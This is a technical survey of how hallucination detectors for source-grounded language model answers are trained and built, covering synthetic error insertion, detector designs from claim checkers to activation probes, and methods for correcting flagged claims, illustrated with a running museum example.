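Marked spans can teach a detector where errors are but not why they are wrong, so Bai and colleagues designed InFi-Check to supply the reasons as well. Language models first write a short text about a news or encyclopedia document and link each sentence to the document sentences that support it. Several models vote on these links, and a model rewrites sentences that lack good support.

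For each text, the model that inserts errors receives an error type and a strategy for producing it. It analyses the original sentence, plans the change and explains why the result would be wrong before writing the altered sentence. Each training example contains the altered sentence, the evidence, the error type, the explanation and the original sentence as the correction. Because the model writes the explanation while planning the error, the explanation describes the actual change. A model that explained the error afterwards would first have to find it.

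Several of InFi-Check's nine strategies do more than replace a fact with a random alternative. When InFi-Check swaps a name, it takes the new name from elsewhere in the same document, so a detector can't catch the error just by searching for words that the source lacks. Another strategy merges two related sentences and attributes everything in them to one subject. For example, if a museum opened in 1987 and the gallery next door later opened a café, the merged sentence might say that the museum opened in 1987 and later opened a café.

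The pipeline produced 15,660 training examples. Expert annotators reviewed a sample of 100 and agreed with 95% of the inserted hallucinations. That is a strong result for a largely automatic process, but the sample is too small to measure how reliable each of the nine strategies is.

### Changing the source instead of the answer

Hallucinated examples can also be made by changing the sources instead of the answer. For one of their error types, Cho and colleagues take a correct answer and replace all ten of its source passages with others on the same subject that lack the necessary information. For the museum, they could keep "The museum drew 56,000 visitors in 2024" but supply pages about its building and opening hours. The sentence would still be true, but it would now be an unsupported addition.

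With this method, the hallucinated answer has exactly the same wording as a correct one. This is a large advantage because the detector can't learn to recognise the inserting model's style and has to read the source.

The replacement passages need careful checking, however, because a similar passage may well contain the same fact. Cho and colleagues ask a language model whether each candidate answers the user's question and whether it contains the evidence behind the original answer. They use only passages for which both answers are no, and people inspect the passages the model selects.

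For the other main types of error, a model first chooses a suitable place in the conversation, for example a reply full of numbers when it needs to insert a contradiction. It then makes small edits to the answer itself, such as changing a rate or a date, removing a word like "only", or inventing an exception to a rule.

### The choice of inserting model

Tan and colleagues tried six models for inserting errors, on ten passages each, before choosing three for FRED. They used several so that the detector would not depend on one model's patterns. Llama 4 Maverick made seven mistakes that no program could repair, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and the small Gemma 2 9B made one each. Ten passages are too few to rank the models between these extremes, but the results show that a newer or larger model is not necessarily better at inserting errors.

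Cho and colleagues offer a good view of what those habits can do. They used both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to insert errors into the same conversations for their test set, though they used only GPT-4o for the training set. They then measured how many of each model's errors various detectors caught:

| Error type | Detector | Caught when GPT-4o inserted the error | Caught when Gemini inserted the error |
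|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | GPT-5 | 84% | 85% |
| Contradiction | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 84% |
| Unsupported addition | GPT-5 | 77% | 62% |
| Unsupported addition | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 59% |
| Irrelevant answer | GPT-5 | 82% | 41% |
| Irrelevant answer | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 68% |

The choice of model for inserting errors hardly matters for contradictions, but it matters a great deal for irrelevant answers and unsupported additions. Cho and colleagues explain that, for irrelevant answers, GPT-4o tended to go off topic, while Gemini used a nearby fact from the same document that answered a different question. For example, when a user asked when some monitoring would start, Gemini gave the date the regulation took effect. Cho and colleagues describe the gap between the models as modest for most other types, but in their results it is also large for unsupported additions.

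A team that uses only one model to insert errors may train its detector mostly on errors that are easy to detect, without noticing. Adding a second model takes little extra work, and the team can tell whether it was needed by comparing how often a detector catches each model's errors.

### Using a model as a filter

Simple rules can catch a broken tag or an unchanged number, but they can't determine whether a new claim really conflicts with the source. Many teams check this with another language model, or even the same one that wrote the claim.

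Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o both to insert errors and to check them when they built HAD. For each of 11 error types, they sampled 10,000 correct items and had GPT-4o produce five altered candidates per item, each with a single error. The prompt included three examples of the error type, which the team varied from item to item to avoid repetitive errors. GPT-4o then checked the results against written criteria. The marked span had to contain the error, the rest of the output had to be free of errors, and the error had to fit its type. The pass rate was 82.3%, which left 90,088 hallucinated examples.

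The researchers also sampled 1,240 items from the data to build a test set. Two researchers independently checked each item against the same criteria, and only 66.37% of the items passed. Some of the rejected items may have contained a real error of the wrong type, which matters less for a detector that only has to find errors. Even so, the model's checks were clearly more lenient than the human ones.

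The filter also made little difference to the finished detector. Xu and colleagues trained one version on filtered examples and another on the same number of unfiltered examples. Their F1 scores, averaged across the error types, were 76.29% and 75.65%, a difference small enough to be chance. One likely reason the filter helped so little is that a model tends to miss the same problems when checking text as when writing it.

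Cho and colleagues had a model rate each inserted error in their training set from 1 to 3, once for whether it was the intended type and once for whether it sounded natural. They discarded anything that scored below 2 on either scale and kept 85.2% of the conversations. In a validation sample, the model agreed with human annotators on the error type 77% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 85% of the time.

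We can't rank the pipelines by these pass rates, because a high rate may mean that the model inserted errors well or that the filter was lax. Having people read a random sample of the examples that passed is more informative, and a few hundred examples are enough to reveal a failure rate like HAD's.

### What goes wrong

**The altered answer is still correct.** A model asked to make a subtle change sometimes only rephrases the text. If it replaces "56,000 visitors" with "more than 50,000 visitors", the answer is less precise but the source still supports it. Labelling it hallucinated trains the detector to flag harmless paraphrases. The usual sign of this problem is that reviewers or strong models keep disagreeing with the labels on small edits. InFi-Check is especially prone to it because one of its strategies makes a phrase less specific, so Bai and colleagues use a two-stage model check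 to confirm that each such change distorts the meaning.

Changing the wording of a direct quotation can make it false even if the meaning stays the same. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, inserted errors into legal briefs, sometimes by replacing one or two quoted words with synonyms. These quotations were false because the court had not used those words.

**The wording can reveal an inserted error.** The word "incorrect" is an obvious hint, but a sentence's topic can also be one. In FRED's bond example, the unsupported sentence mentions "confidential" projects. If many unsupported sentences in the training data concern secret or private matters, the detector may learn to flag those topics instead of checking the source.

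If an answer mentions the 56,000 visitors twice and the inserting model changes only one of the numbers, the detector can also find the error without reading the source, because the numbers don't match. When Liu and colleagues falsify a case name or citation in a brief, they therefore change it everywhere it occurs. The instructions can also reveal the label if only answers with errors come with a request to explain them. Kovács and colleagues, who ask their detector to explain errors in code, therefore include the same request with clean code answers.

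A good test for such hints is to train a small classifier on the answers without their sources. If its balanced accuracy is well above 50%, something in the wording reveals the labels. Some of its success may be legitimate, since a few errors conflict with common knowledge or with other parts of the answer. Reading the examples it classifies most confidently should show which explanation is right.

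**The source lacks evidence for correct text.** Suppose a correct piece of code calls a function defined in another file. If the training example leaves out that file, the detector can't tell the function from an invented one. A detector trained on many such examples will either flag real functions or miss invented ones.

Kovács and colleagues add the missing definitions from the edited files and the other files that the code uses. They take these definitions from the version of the project that existed at the time, because a function may have changed or disappeared since then. For outside libraries, they look up the function in a documentation index. The same problem can arise in prose if the model that wrote the correct answer read a whole report but the detector receives only three pages of it.

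**The starting text already contains errors.** Error insertion assumes that everything outside the inserted span is correct. Liu and colleagues tried to ensure this by using federal appeals court briefs filed before 2022, when lawyers were unlikely to be using language models. But human writers also make mistakes, and the team's citation checker found several wrong citations in older briefs from state supreme courts. Unmarked errors like these train the detector to accept false claims, and in a test set they cause correct detections to be scored as false positives.

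**Inserted errors are too small and too separate.** *ZINA* (Wada, Matsuda et al., 2025) compared inserted and natural errors in image captions and found that the inserted errors were shorter for all six types. Wrong names of people and places, for example, averaged 1.77 words when inserted and 2.99 when natural. Captions are not answers based on source documents, but the prompts used to insert errors into such answers also ask for the smallest possible change.

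Natural errors also tend to lead to more errors. If a model mentions apples that are not in the picture, it may then describe their colour and the bowl they are in. Wada and colleagues reproduce this by having the model that inserts errors record which errors depend on which. A program can then remove the apples along with every later claim about them, which turns one caption into several consistent training examples. By contrast, HAD and K-FinHallu insert a single error into each altered example. Only a test on natural errors can show whether detectors trained this way also catch them.

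Some errors are hard to insert convincingly. Liu and colleagues had the most trouble inserting errors in which a real court case is cited for something the court did not decide. They added 300 statements that language models had written about court decisions, checked each one by hand, and found only 42 free of hallucinations. For difficult types like this, a modest number of natural examples may be worth collecting and labelling by hand.

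**There are too few clean examples.** A detector that rarely sees a correct answer in training may learn to find something wrong with every answer. The sign is high recall with low precision, especially on answers that people have confirmed to be correct. The pipelines differ widely in how many clean examples they include:

| Pipeline | Where the correct answers come from | Training examples | Clean share |
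|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Existing answers to financial questions | 36,000, including a small validation set | 32.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | Existing answers for many kinds of task | 90,172 | About a third |
| Bai and colleagues | Texts that models wrote from documents | 15,660 | About 10% |
| Kovács and colleagues | Real code fixes and model-written answers | 66,368 new examples | About half |
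| Cho and colleagues | Model-written conversations | 2,624 | Half |

InFi-Check's low share of clean examples carries much less risk than it would for a detector that judges whole answers, because its detector works sentence by sentence and an altered text can still contain many correct sentences. If only one example in ten were clean, a whole-answer detector could be right 90% of the time in training by flagging everything. A third to a half is a safer starting point, and a team can add more clean examples if the detector flags too many correct answers.

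**Related examples end up in both training and test data.** One document can produce many examples. InFi-Check makes nine altered versions of each text and keeps the original as the tenth example. If some of these go into the training set and others into the test set, the detector can do well by memorizing the correct version. Splitting the examples at random does not prevent this, so all examples from the same source have to go into the same set. Bai and colleagues test on different documents than they train on, Kovács and colleagues on different software projects, and Cho and colleagues on documents from different institutions.

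## Building a detector

A detector trained on labelled examples can give a whole answer one score, mark individual words or, less often, explain what is wrong. A general language model can also act as a detector with only written instructions. The right design depends mostly on how long the sources are, how precisely errors need to be located, and whether the team controls the model that writes the answers.

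### Scoring text against its source

The simplest detector is a claim checker, which takes the source and a piece of text and returns a score for how likely the source is to support the text. Training one requires pairs of documents and claims, each labeled yes or no for whether the document supports the claim.

MiniCheck is a well-known checker that was trained on synthetic pairs and scores one sentence at a time. One version has 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. MiniCheck should give both sentences of the museum answer a low score. HHEM, from the company Vectara, can score a whole answer in one call, so it should return a single low score. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used HHEM this way and treated any answer scoring below 0.5 as hallucinated. Neither checker's scores show that the opening year is right and the visitor count is wrong.

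A detector that scores a long answer as a whole can easily miss one error among many correct statements. Yu and colleagues tested HHEM on 408 answers from RAGTruth that annotators had relabelled more thoroughly. Every answer it flagged was hallucinated, but it caught only 27% of the hallucinated ones. Scoring each sentence separately avoids this problem, but for a sentence like "Most of them came from abroad", the detector also needs either the previous sentence or a rewritten version that makes clear what "them" refers to.

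Checkers can also fail on kinds of source they were not trained on. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) tested several detectors on six types of task. MiniCheck's sentence-level F1 was 0.74 on summaries but 0.49 on texts written from structured data (JSON records). It was close to useless on code, where Kovács and colleagues measured a recall of 100% and a precision of 50% on a test set in which half the answers were hallucinated. A checker would get the same scores by flagging every answer.

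### Splitting the answer into claims

RT4CHART, the system that Yu and colleagues built, breaks an answer into smaller claims and checks each one. It needs no training, because a general language model (GPT-4o mini by default) does both jobs:

1. The model rewrites each sentence of the answer as one or more claims that make sense on their own. It does not see the source at this stage, so the source can't influence how it words the claims.
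2. A program divides the source into chunks of 25 sentences, each sharing 10 sentences with the next.
3. The model compares every claim with every chunk and labels it supported, contradicted or not found. If any chunk contradicts the claim, the provisional label is "contradicted". Otherwise, one supporting chunk is enough for "supported".
4. The model checks each claim again, this time against the full source. If a chunk supported or contradicted the claim, the model receives that chunk as a hint, but it must find the evidence again for itself.
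5. The program flags the answer if any claim is contradicted or not found, and traces each such claim back to its sentence.

For the museum answer, RT4CHART should return three claims. It should label the opening year as supported and the visitor count as contradicted, with the first sentence of the source as evidence for both. It should label the claim about foreign visitors as not found, with no evidence.

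The check against the full source is meant for claims whose support is spread over several chunks. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, an answer states that verified new users can extend a free trial once, by seven days. One part of the source limits extensions to verified new users and another gives the seven days, so no single chunk supports the whole claim. This second check raised recall from 66% to 72% on the 408 relabelled answers, but made no difference to F1 on a larger test set. Reducing the chunks to 15 sentences with the same overlap cut precision from 77% to 64%.

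Splitting can introduce errors. If the model shortens "drew 56,000 visitors in 2024" to "drew 56,000 visitors", a wrong year in the answer will go unnoticed. It can also expand "most of them" wrongly, for example to "most visitors since 1987", or lose the connection between two facts. If it splits "visitor numbers rose because entry became free" into "visitor numbers rose" and "entry became free", the source may support both claims even if it gives a different cause for the rise. Yu and colleagues therefore instruct the model to keep negations, quantities, times and expressions of certainty.

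Belikova and Rykov argue that splitting an answer into claims is part of the detector, not just preparation for it, because it affects the score. If the score is the share of claims that are supported, splitting a correct sentence into more claims raises the score without improving the answer.

Yu and colleagues compared splitting an answer into claims one sentence at a time with splitting the whole answer at once. Overall F1 was almost the same, at 0.844 and 0.839. The sentence method caught more hallucinated answers but also flagged more clean ones. More importantly in practice, it keeps every claim linked to its sentence, so it can show where in the answer an error is, which the other method can't do.

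RT4CHART's full pipeline helps most with locating errors. When asked to list the errors directly, GPT-4o mini had an F1 of 0.73 for whole answers, compared with 0.78 for the full pipeline. For spans, the scores were 0.08 and 0.40. RT4CHART still often marks a whole sentence when only a few words are wrong. It also tends to miss changes in certainty, such as a "may" that becomes a "will", and to flag correct answers when the source is repetitive or contradicts itself.

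### Labelling every token

A token classifier gives each token of the answer a probability of being hallucinated. Kovács and Recski (2025) built the first *LettuceDetect* model this way, starting from ModernBERT. ModernBERT is an encoder, a model that reads text in both directions but doesn't generate any, so it can use the words on both sides of a number such as "65,000" when classifying it.

The input is the source, the question and the answer, joined into one sequence with markers between them. In training, each answer token is labelled 0 for supported or 1 for hallucinated. The source and question tokens have no labels and don't count towards the training error, so they serve only as evidence. Kovács and Recski trained on RAGTruth for six passes through the data, with inputs of up to 4,096 tokens, and kept the version with the best token-level F1.

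To get spans, a program joins neighbouring tokens whose probability is above 0.5. With made-up but plausible numbers, the output for part of the museum answer could be:

| Text | drew | 65,000 | visitors | Most | of | them | came | from | abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The program would report two spans, "65,000" and "Most of them came from abroad". If the probability for "of" dropped to 0.45, the second span would split in two, even though it is one error. The cut-off of 0.5 is only a default. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) uses 0.68, which gave the best F1 on a separate set of examples.

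These models are small and fast. The larger LettuceDetect model has 396 million parameters, and Kovács and Recski report speeds of 30 to 60 answers per second on one graphics processor. But the basic design doesn't identify the type of error, explain it or give the correct value. It also has a hard limit on input length. If a source is too long, part of the input has to be cut, and a correct claim can look unsupported because its evidence is missing.

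Kovács and colleagues later trained a version with a longer limit of 8,192 tokens. It is built on mmBERT, a multilingual encoder with 307 million parameters, and was trained for three passes over the data. To label errors by type, they froze this detector and trained a second classifier to compare each span with descriptions of the categories. This two-step system takes little compute to run, but mistakes from both steps add up. When a span counted as correct only if its category was also right, the system's F1 was 0.46, compared with 0.59 for their larger detector, which finds and classifies errors together.

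The token classifier PsiloQA was trained on too few clean answers; 96% of the answers in its training data contained a hallucination. Huang and Lane found that it marked far too much text as hallucinated when errors were rare, and its span F1 was only 0.07 on RAGTruth questions. They recommend training on a balance of clean and hallucinated answers, with errors making up the same share of an answer as in real use.

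### Generating a list of errors

A generative detector writes out the errors it finds. The strongest detector that Kovács and colleagues built is a version of Qwen3.5-2B, an open language model with 2 billion parameters. Its prompt contains the definition of a hallucinated span, the list of error types, the user's request, the source and the answer. For the museum answer, the correct output is:

```
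{"hallucinated_spans": [
  {"text": "65,000",
   "category": "contradiction",
   "subcategory": "numerical"},
  {"text": "Most of them came from abroad",
   "category": "unsupported_addition",
   "subcategory": "claim"}
]}
```

If there are no errors, the list is empty. The model learns by imitating correct outputs like this one, a method known as supervised fine-tuning. Kovács and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Their settings were:

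| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Training examples | 145,250, including RAGTruth and PsiloQA |
| LoRA | Rank 32, alpha 64, no dropout |
| Learning rate | 0.0002, with a warm-up over the first 3% of training and then a linear decrease |
| Weight decay | 0.01 |
| Passes through the data | 2 |
| Effective batch size | 32 |
| Longest input | 32,768 tokens |
| Number format | bf16 |

The output contains text but no positions, so a program searches the answer for each returned string. It finds "65,000" at characters 36 to 41 and "Most of them came from abroad" at characters 61 to 89. The search fails if the model changes even one character while copying. If a returned string such as "2024" appears more than once in the answer, the search also doesn't identify which occurrence is wrong. Asking the model for a few words of context around each error would usually resolve this.

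FAVA and FRED avoid the search by returning the whole answer with tags around the errors, but this makes the output much longer and again risks stray changes outside the tags.

The Qwen detector's F1 for spans was 0.69 across all test sets, compared with 0.64 for the mmBERT classifier. The difference ranged from 0.02 on PsiloQA to 0.17 on questions about research papers. The Qwen model is more than six times as large and accepts inputs four times as long, so the results don't show how much of the difference is due to the output format.

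### Prompting a judge

An LLM judge can use the same kind of prompt with no training. Kovács and colleagues gave general models nearly the same instructions that they used to train their own detector. A complete prompt specifies:

- that the source is the only trusted evidence
- what counts as a hallucinated claim
- which unit to judge, such as the answer, a claim or a span
- how to format the result, including what to return when there are no errors

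After the instructions, the prompt gives the request, the source and the answer, each labelled. For the museum answer, a judge with these instructions can return the same list as the trained detector. With a different prompt, it could return a single verdict or a written explanation instead.

Letting the model reason before it answers had the largest effect of the choices that Huang and Lane tested. It raised the average F1 for spans from 0.43 to 0.50 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.30 to 0.44 for the much smaller Qwen3-4B. Without reasoning, Qwen3-4B often reported errors in answers that had none. The results include exceptions to Huang and Lane's statement that reasoning helped every model on every task. For example, on questions answered from documents, the reasoning version of OLMo 3 7B scored 0.54 and the version without reasoning scored 0.67.

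Asking a model to think step by step may not help if it hasn't been trained to reason. When Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried this with Qwen2.5-7B in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, its F1 rose only from 16.0 to 16.2 on a scale of 0 to 100.

Automatic prompt optimisation had mixed results. Huang and Lane used a program that searches for better instructions and examples, and gave it only five examples from each combination of dataset and task. GPT-5-mini improved on summaries but got worse on open-ended questions. OLMo's scores changed more, rising from 0.54 to 0.79 on questions answered from documents and falling from 0.50 to 0.36 on texts written from data. The researchers think the program fitted the prompt too closely to its few examples. Trying this requires a larger set of labelled answers and a separate set for checking the result.

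Task-specific instructions can help a little. General judges tend to flag correct new code as invented because it isn't in the existing files. Kovács and colleagues wrote a prompt for coding tasks that raised the F1 of Nemotron 3 Ultra (550 billion parameters) from 0.19 to 0.22, but its precision was still only 13%.

The prompt should also specify how much text to mark. In Huang and Lane's test, GPT-5-mini's spans overlapped with about 75% of the human ones, but those that were too long exceeded the annotator's by an average of 23 words. An instruction to copy the shortest phrase that needs changing, with an example like "65,000", makes it clearer to the judge how much to mark.

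### Training a model to reason or explain

Small models can also learn to reason about a source before giving a verdict. HalluGuard, by Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025), takes a document and one claim and returns "grounded" or "hallucinated" with a justification. It is based on Qwen3-4B and accepts up to 32,768 tokens. For the museum's visitor count, it should return "hallucinated" and explain that the source gives 56,000. A setting in the prompt turns off the reasoning for speed, but the model still gives a justification.

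HalluGuard learns from 75,360 pairs of responses instead of a reinforcement learning reward. Each pair has a preferred response from Qwen3-32B and a rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. The dataset includes only pairs in which the larger model's verdict matched the label and two other models both chose its response as the better one. The training method, ORPO, teaches the model to imitate the preferred response and makes the rejected one less likely.

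The weaker responses may often have been too easy to reject. On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of human-labelled test sets, Qwen3-0.6B had a balanced accuracy of 35%, which is worse than guessing. HalluGuard reached 75.7%, a modest improvement on the original Qwen3-4B's 73.8%.

Reinforcement learning works differently. The model produces several responses to the same example, and a program gives each one a reward. FaithLens, by Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), and RL4HS, the detector that Su and colleagues built, both use a method called GRPO, which compares each reward $R_i$ with the others in its group:

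$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Responses with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

FaithLens has 8 billion parameters and, like HalluGuard, returns a verdict and an explanation for one claim. It first imitates explanations written by DeepSeek-V3.2. Si and colleagues discarded any explanation that came with a wrong verdict or that didn't make the correct verdict more likely. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward is

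$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} + R_{\text{explanation}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

FaithLens's reward has three parts, each scored 0 or 1. The first checks the verdict. For the second, a weaker model reads the document, the claim and the explanation, and FaithLens gets the point if that model reaches the correct verdict. The third checks the format. The second part rewards useful explanations without paying people to grade them, but an explanation might earn the point just by making the right verdict obvious, even if its reasons are poor.

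RL4HS reasons first and then returns a list of spans, with no types. Its reward depends on how well these match the labelled spans:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if there are no errors and the model lists none} \\ \text{span } F_1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here, span F1 measures how many characters the two sets of spans share. In the museum answer, "65,000" has 6 characters and "Most of them came from abroad" has 29. A response that lists only the wrong number has a precision of 100% and a recall of 6 out of 35, for a reward of 0.29. One that lists only the longer error gets 0.91. The model therefore gets much less reward for finding short errors, even though a wrong number can be the more serious mistake.

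Su and colleagues found that this reward also led the model to return empty lists more and more often during training, which lowered its recall. An empty list earns full marks on a clean answer, whereas the model has to find the right text in a hallucinated one. They therefore halved $A_i$ for clean answers. Reducing the reward for clean answers would not have helped, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. With the 7-billion-parameter model, halving $A_i$ raised average recall from 47% to 51% and lowered precision from 65% to 63%. F1 rose from 54.2 to 55.9, compared with 50.1 for a model that only imitated correct outputs.

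*SOPO* (2026) objects that a single reward has to reflect whether the model found a real error, marked all of it and put the boundaries in the right place, so a low reward doesn't show which of these went wrong. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) has one model invent errors for another to find. The small model that invents the errors can't mark them reliably, so the method drops span rewards and bases the reward only on whether the detector's verdict is correct.

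A detector's written explanation is useful to a reviewer, but it can be wrong too. Huang, Wen and colleagues found in *RLSeek* that when reasoning detectors gave wrong verdicts, their reasoning was often not tied to evidence in the source. A simple safeguard is to require the detector to quote the source for every contradiction it reports, and have a program check that the quotation appears there.

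### Reading a model's internal activations

A language model processes text in layers, and the numbers these layers compute are called activations. They include attention weights, which measure how much the model draws on each earlier part of the text. Some detectors use activations to estimate whether an answer is based on the source or on knowledge stored in the model.

*InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses Qwen3-0.6B to calculate two kinds of score for each answer sentence. The first measures use of the source, by comparing the sentence's meaning with that of the source passage that gets the most attention. The second estimates how much stored knowledge the model adds, by measuring how much the feed-forward network in each layer changes its predictions for the next word. Each sentence gets 476 scores in total, and a small classifier learns which combinations indicate a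 hallucination. It should flag both sentences of the museum answer.

The activations can come from a different model than the one that wrote the answer. InterpDetect's classifier, trained on answers by Qwen3-0.6B, caught 94% of GPT-4.1 mini's hallucinated answers, with a precision of 63%. But LettuceDetect produced the training labels and other language models checked them, so the classifier probably learned some of their mistakes.

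*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) describes a detector in which a separate open model reads the source, the question and the finished answer once. The system extracts eighteen signals, including attention to the source, how widely that attention spreads, and whether it fades towards the end of the answer. Four classifiers use these signals, and a fifth combines their results into one probability for the whole answer. One of the signals is HHEM's score, so the system doesn't rely on activations alone.

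Singh and colleagues tried seven models for reading the answers, with 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters. On RAGTruth, the detector had an 81% to 84% chance of ranking a random hallucinated answer above a random clean one, whichever model it used, so a small model is nearly as good as a large one here. The detector did worse on longer sources. The researchers had cut every training source to 1,200 characters, or about 200 words, while sources in LLM-AggreFact average about 3,000 characters. On LLM-AggreFact, some signals even indicated the opposite of what they should, and balanced accuracy was 5 to 8 percentage points below that of a small version of MiniCheck.

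RAGognizer, by Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026), puts the detector inside the model that writes the answer. A small neural network attached to a middle layer estimates whether each new token is hallucinated. Training adjusts this network and the writing model together, using the sum of two errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{writing}} + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{detection}}$$

The first term measures how well the model predicts the next token of the answer, and the second measures how well it detects hallucinated tokens. Ridder and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1, which gives the two terms equal weight.

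RAGognizer could flag "65,000" as soon as the model writes it, and a system could then stop or try again. The second museum error is harder to catch early, because "Most of them" could still lead to a supported claim. RAGognizer may mark only "abroad", while an encoder that reads the finished sentence can mark all of it.

The joint training also makes the model hallucinate less when it answers. On a test in which half the questions had no answer in the source, the share of hallucinated answers from Llama 2 7B fell from 57% to 13%. After training, it declined about 45% of the questions, close to the correct 50%. However, this method requires access to the model's parameters in order to retrain it, which a team using a closed model through an online service doesn't have.

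### Choosing a design

| Design | What it needs | What it returns | Source length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim checker (MiniCheck, HHEM) | Source and a sentence or whole answer | A support score | Depends on the checker |
| Claim splitting (RT4CHART) | A general language model and many calls per answer | A label and evidence for each claim, traced to a sentence | Limited by the language model, which must read the full source in the last check |
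| Token classifier (LettuceDetect, mmBERT) | Training answers with marked spans | Spans, with types only if a second classifier adds them | 4,096 or 8,192 tokens in training, including the answer |
| Generative detector (Qwen3.5-2B) | Training answers with marked and typed spans | Spans and types | 32,768 tokens, including the answer |
| LLM judge | A prompt and a general language model | Whatever the prompt requests | Limited by the language model |
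| Verdict with explanation (HalluGuard, FaithLens) | Source and one claim | A verdict and reasons | 32,768 tokens for HalluGuard |
| Reasoning span detector (RL4HS) | Training answers with marked spans | Spans | Limited by the base model |
| Activations of a separate model (InterpDetect, Singh and colleagues) | An open model and labelled answers | A score for each sentence or answer | Weak on sources longer than those in training |
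| Detection head (RAGognizer) | The parameters of the model that writes the answers | A probability for each token during writing | Limited by the writing model |

Only the detection head needs access to the generator, so this requirement rules out the fewest options. A detection head is worth considering mainly for a team that already trains its own model and wants to catch errors before the user sees them.

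What a detector should output depends on how the output will be used. A single score is enough to decide whether to block an answer, but correcting the answer requires identifying the hallucinated spans. If a reviewer has to approve each answer, evidence or an explanation may save them more time than exact span boundaries.

For sources of a few pages, a token classifier usually takes the least compute to find spans. The Qwen detector or a judge that accepts more text can handle longer sources. A token classifier can also check a longer source one part at a time, keeping the lowest hallucination probability for each answer token, since one supporting passage is enough. This would still flag claims whose evidence is spread over several parts, so it helps to check flagged claims again against the full source.

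A team without labelled examples can start with a judge that reasons before answering. In Huang and Lane's tests, this approach gave the most consistent results across tasks, while trained detectors did best on data similar to their training set. Once people have checked the judge's verdicts, the team can use them as the first training examples for a smaller detector.

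## Correcting the claims that a detector flags

A flag helps the reader only when a person or program acts on it. Six actions are common, and the choice among them depends mainly on whether the source contains a correct version of the claim.

| Action | Museum example | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | Change "65,000" to "56,000" | A contradiction | The new text can be wrong too |
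| Delete | Remove the sentence about foreign visitors | An unsupported addition | Correct text may go with it |
| Mark as unverified | Keep the sentence, with a note that the source doesn't confirm it | An unsupported addition that the reader can check | Readers may ignore the note |
| Regenerate | Ask the model for a new answer | Errors throughout the answer | New errors, and the loss of good text |
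| Decline to answer | State that the documents don't cover where visitors came from | The main point of the answer has no support | Refusing questions that the source does answer |
| Pass to a person | Send the answer and the source to a reviewer | High stakes, or a source that contradicts itself | Cost and delay |

The corrector needs the relevant passage as well as the flag to replace a contradiction. In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026) marked the wrong term in answers to science questions and asked language models to restore the right one without a source. The best model, GPT-4o, restored the original term only 28% of the time. The scoring required exact matches, so some reasonable alternatives may have counted as failures.

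Before deleting an unsupported addition, a system can look for more evidence. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a design that searches for further documents when it has low confidence in a claim. If it still can't verify the claim, it flags it for the user to judge. Flagging suits a reader who can check the claim, such as someone who works at the museum, but deletion is safer for most other readers.

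Deletion can leave a response that no longer answers the question. If the user asked where the museum's visitors come from, removing the second sentence leaves only facts that the user didn't ask for, so the system should decline to answer.

A system can ask the model to revise the flagged parts of an answer instead of regenerating it from scratch. The method in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) does this with hospital summaries, asking the model to keep the supported content. However, a model that misread the source once may misread it again. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of methods that use the same model to write and verify.

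### Correcting the museum answer

The corrector looks up the passage that conflicts with "65,000", copies "56,000" from it, and deletes the sentence about foreign visitors:

> The museum opened in 1987 and drew 56,000 visitors in 2024.

The detector then checks the whole corrected answer, because checking only the new number would miss any text that depended on the old one. For example, if the answer had continued "so it passed the 60,000 mark", that clause would no longer be true after the number was corrected from 65,000 to 56,000.

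*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) found this problem in an answer about whether Homer Simpson needs two hands to count to five. The system corrected the number of fingers on each hand from five to four, but left the conclusion that one hand was enough.

### Early correctors

RARR corrects text that a model has written without source documents. A large language model writes questions about each part of the text, and a web search finds a passage for each question. The model edits the text only if the text disagrees with a passage, and a program rejects very large edits. On long answers to factual questions, the share of fully supported sentences rose from 35% to 43%, and 90% of the answers kept their original intent. An older trained corrector, EFEC, raised support to 48% but kept the intent of only 16% of the answers, often because it reduced a whole answer to one sentence. RARR handles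 unsupported additions poorly because it tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence.

RARR was expensive to run because it used a model with 540 billion parameters. In *PURR*, Chen, Pasupat and colleagues (2023) trained a much smaller corrector on about 6,000 texts with inserted errors, which cost roughly $250 to make. On the same kind of answers, the smaller corrector raised an automatic support score from 45 to 60, while RARR raised it to 54. It also changed slightly less of the text than RARR did.

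GenAudit compares a text with a supplied document, suggests edits and shows the evidence, then lets a person decide which edits to accept. In *GenAudit*, Krishna, Wallace and colleagues (2024) had annotators review its suggestions for summaries by eight models. About 95% of the words it marked as wrong were wrong, and the annotators accepted 78% of its replacements, but it found only 40% of the wrong words. In a separate test, people had three minutes per summary to find inserted errors. They found 62% of the errors without GenAudit and 79% with it. Only four people took part, chosen as the best of 23 applicants, so less careful readers might benefit more or might accept whatever the tool suggests.

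The same study shows that a general model readily rewrites text that needs no correction. About 4% of the words in the summaries were wrong. When GPT-4 corrected the summaries, it deleted 5.7% of the words and added 8.8%. Most of the words it removed or replaced had been correct.

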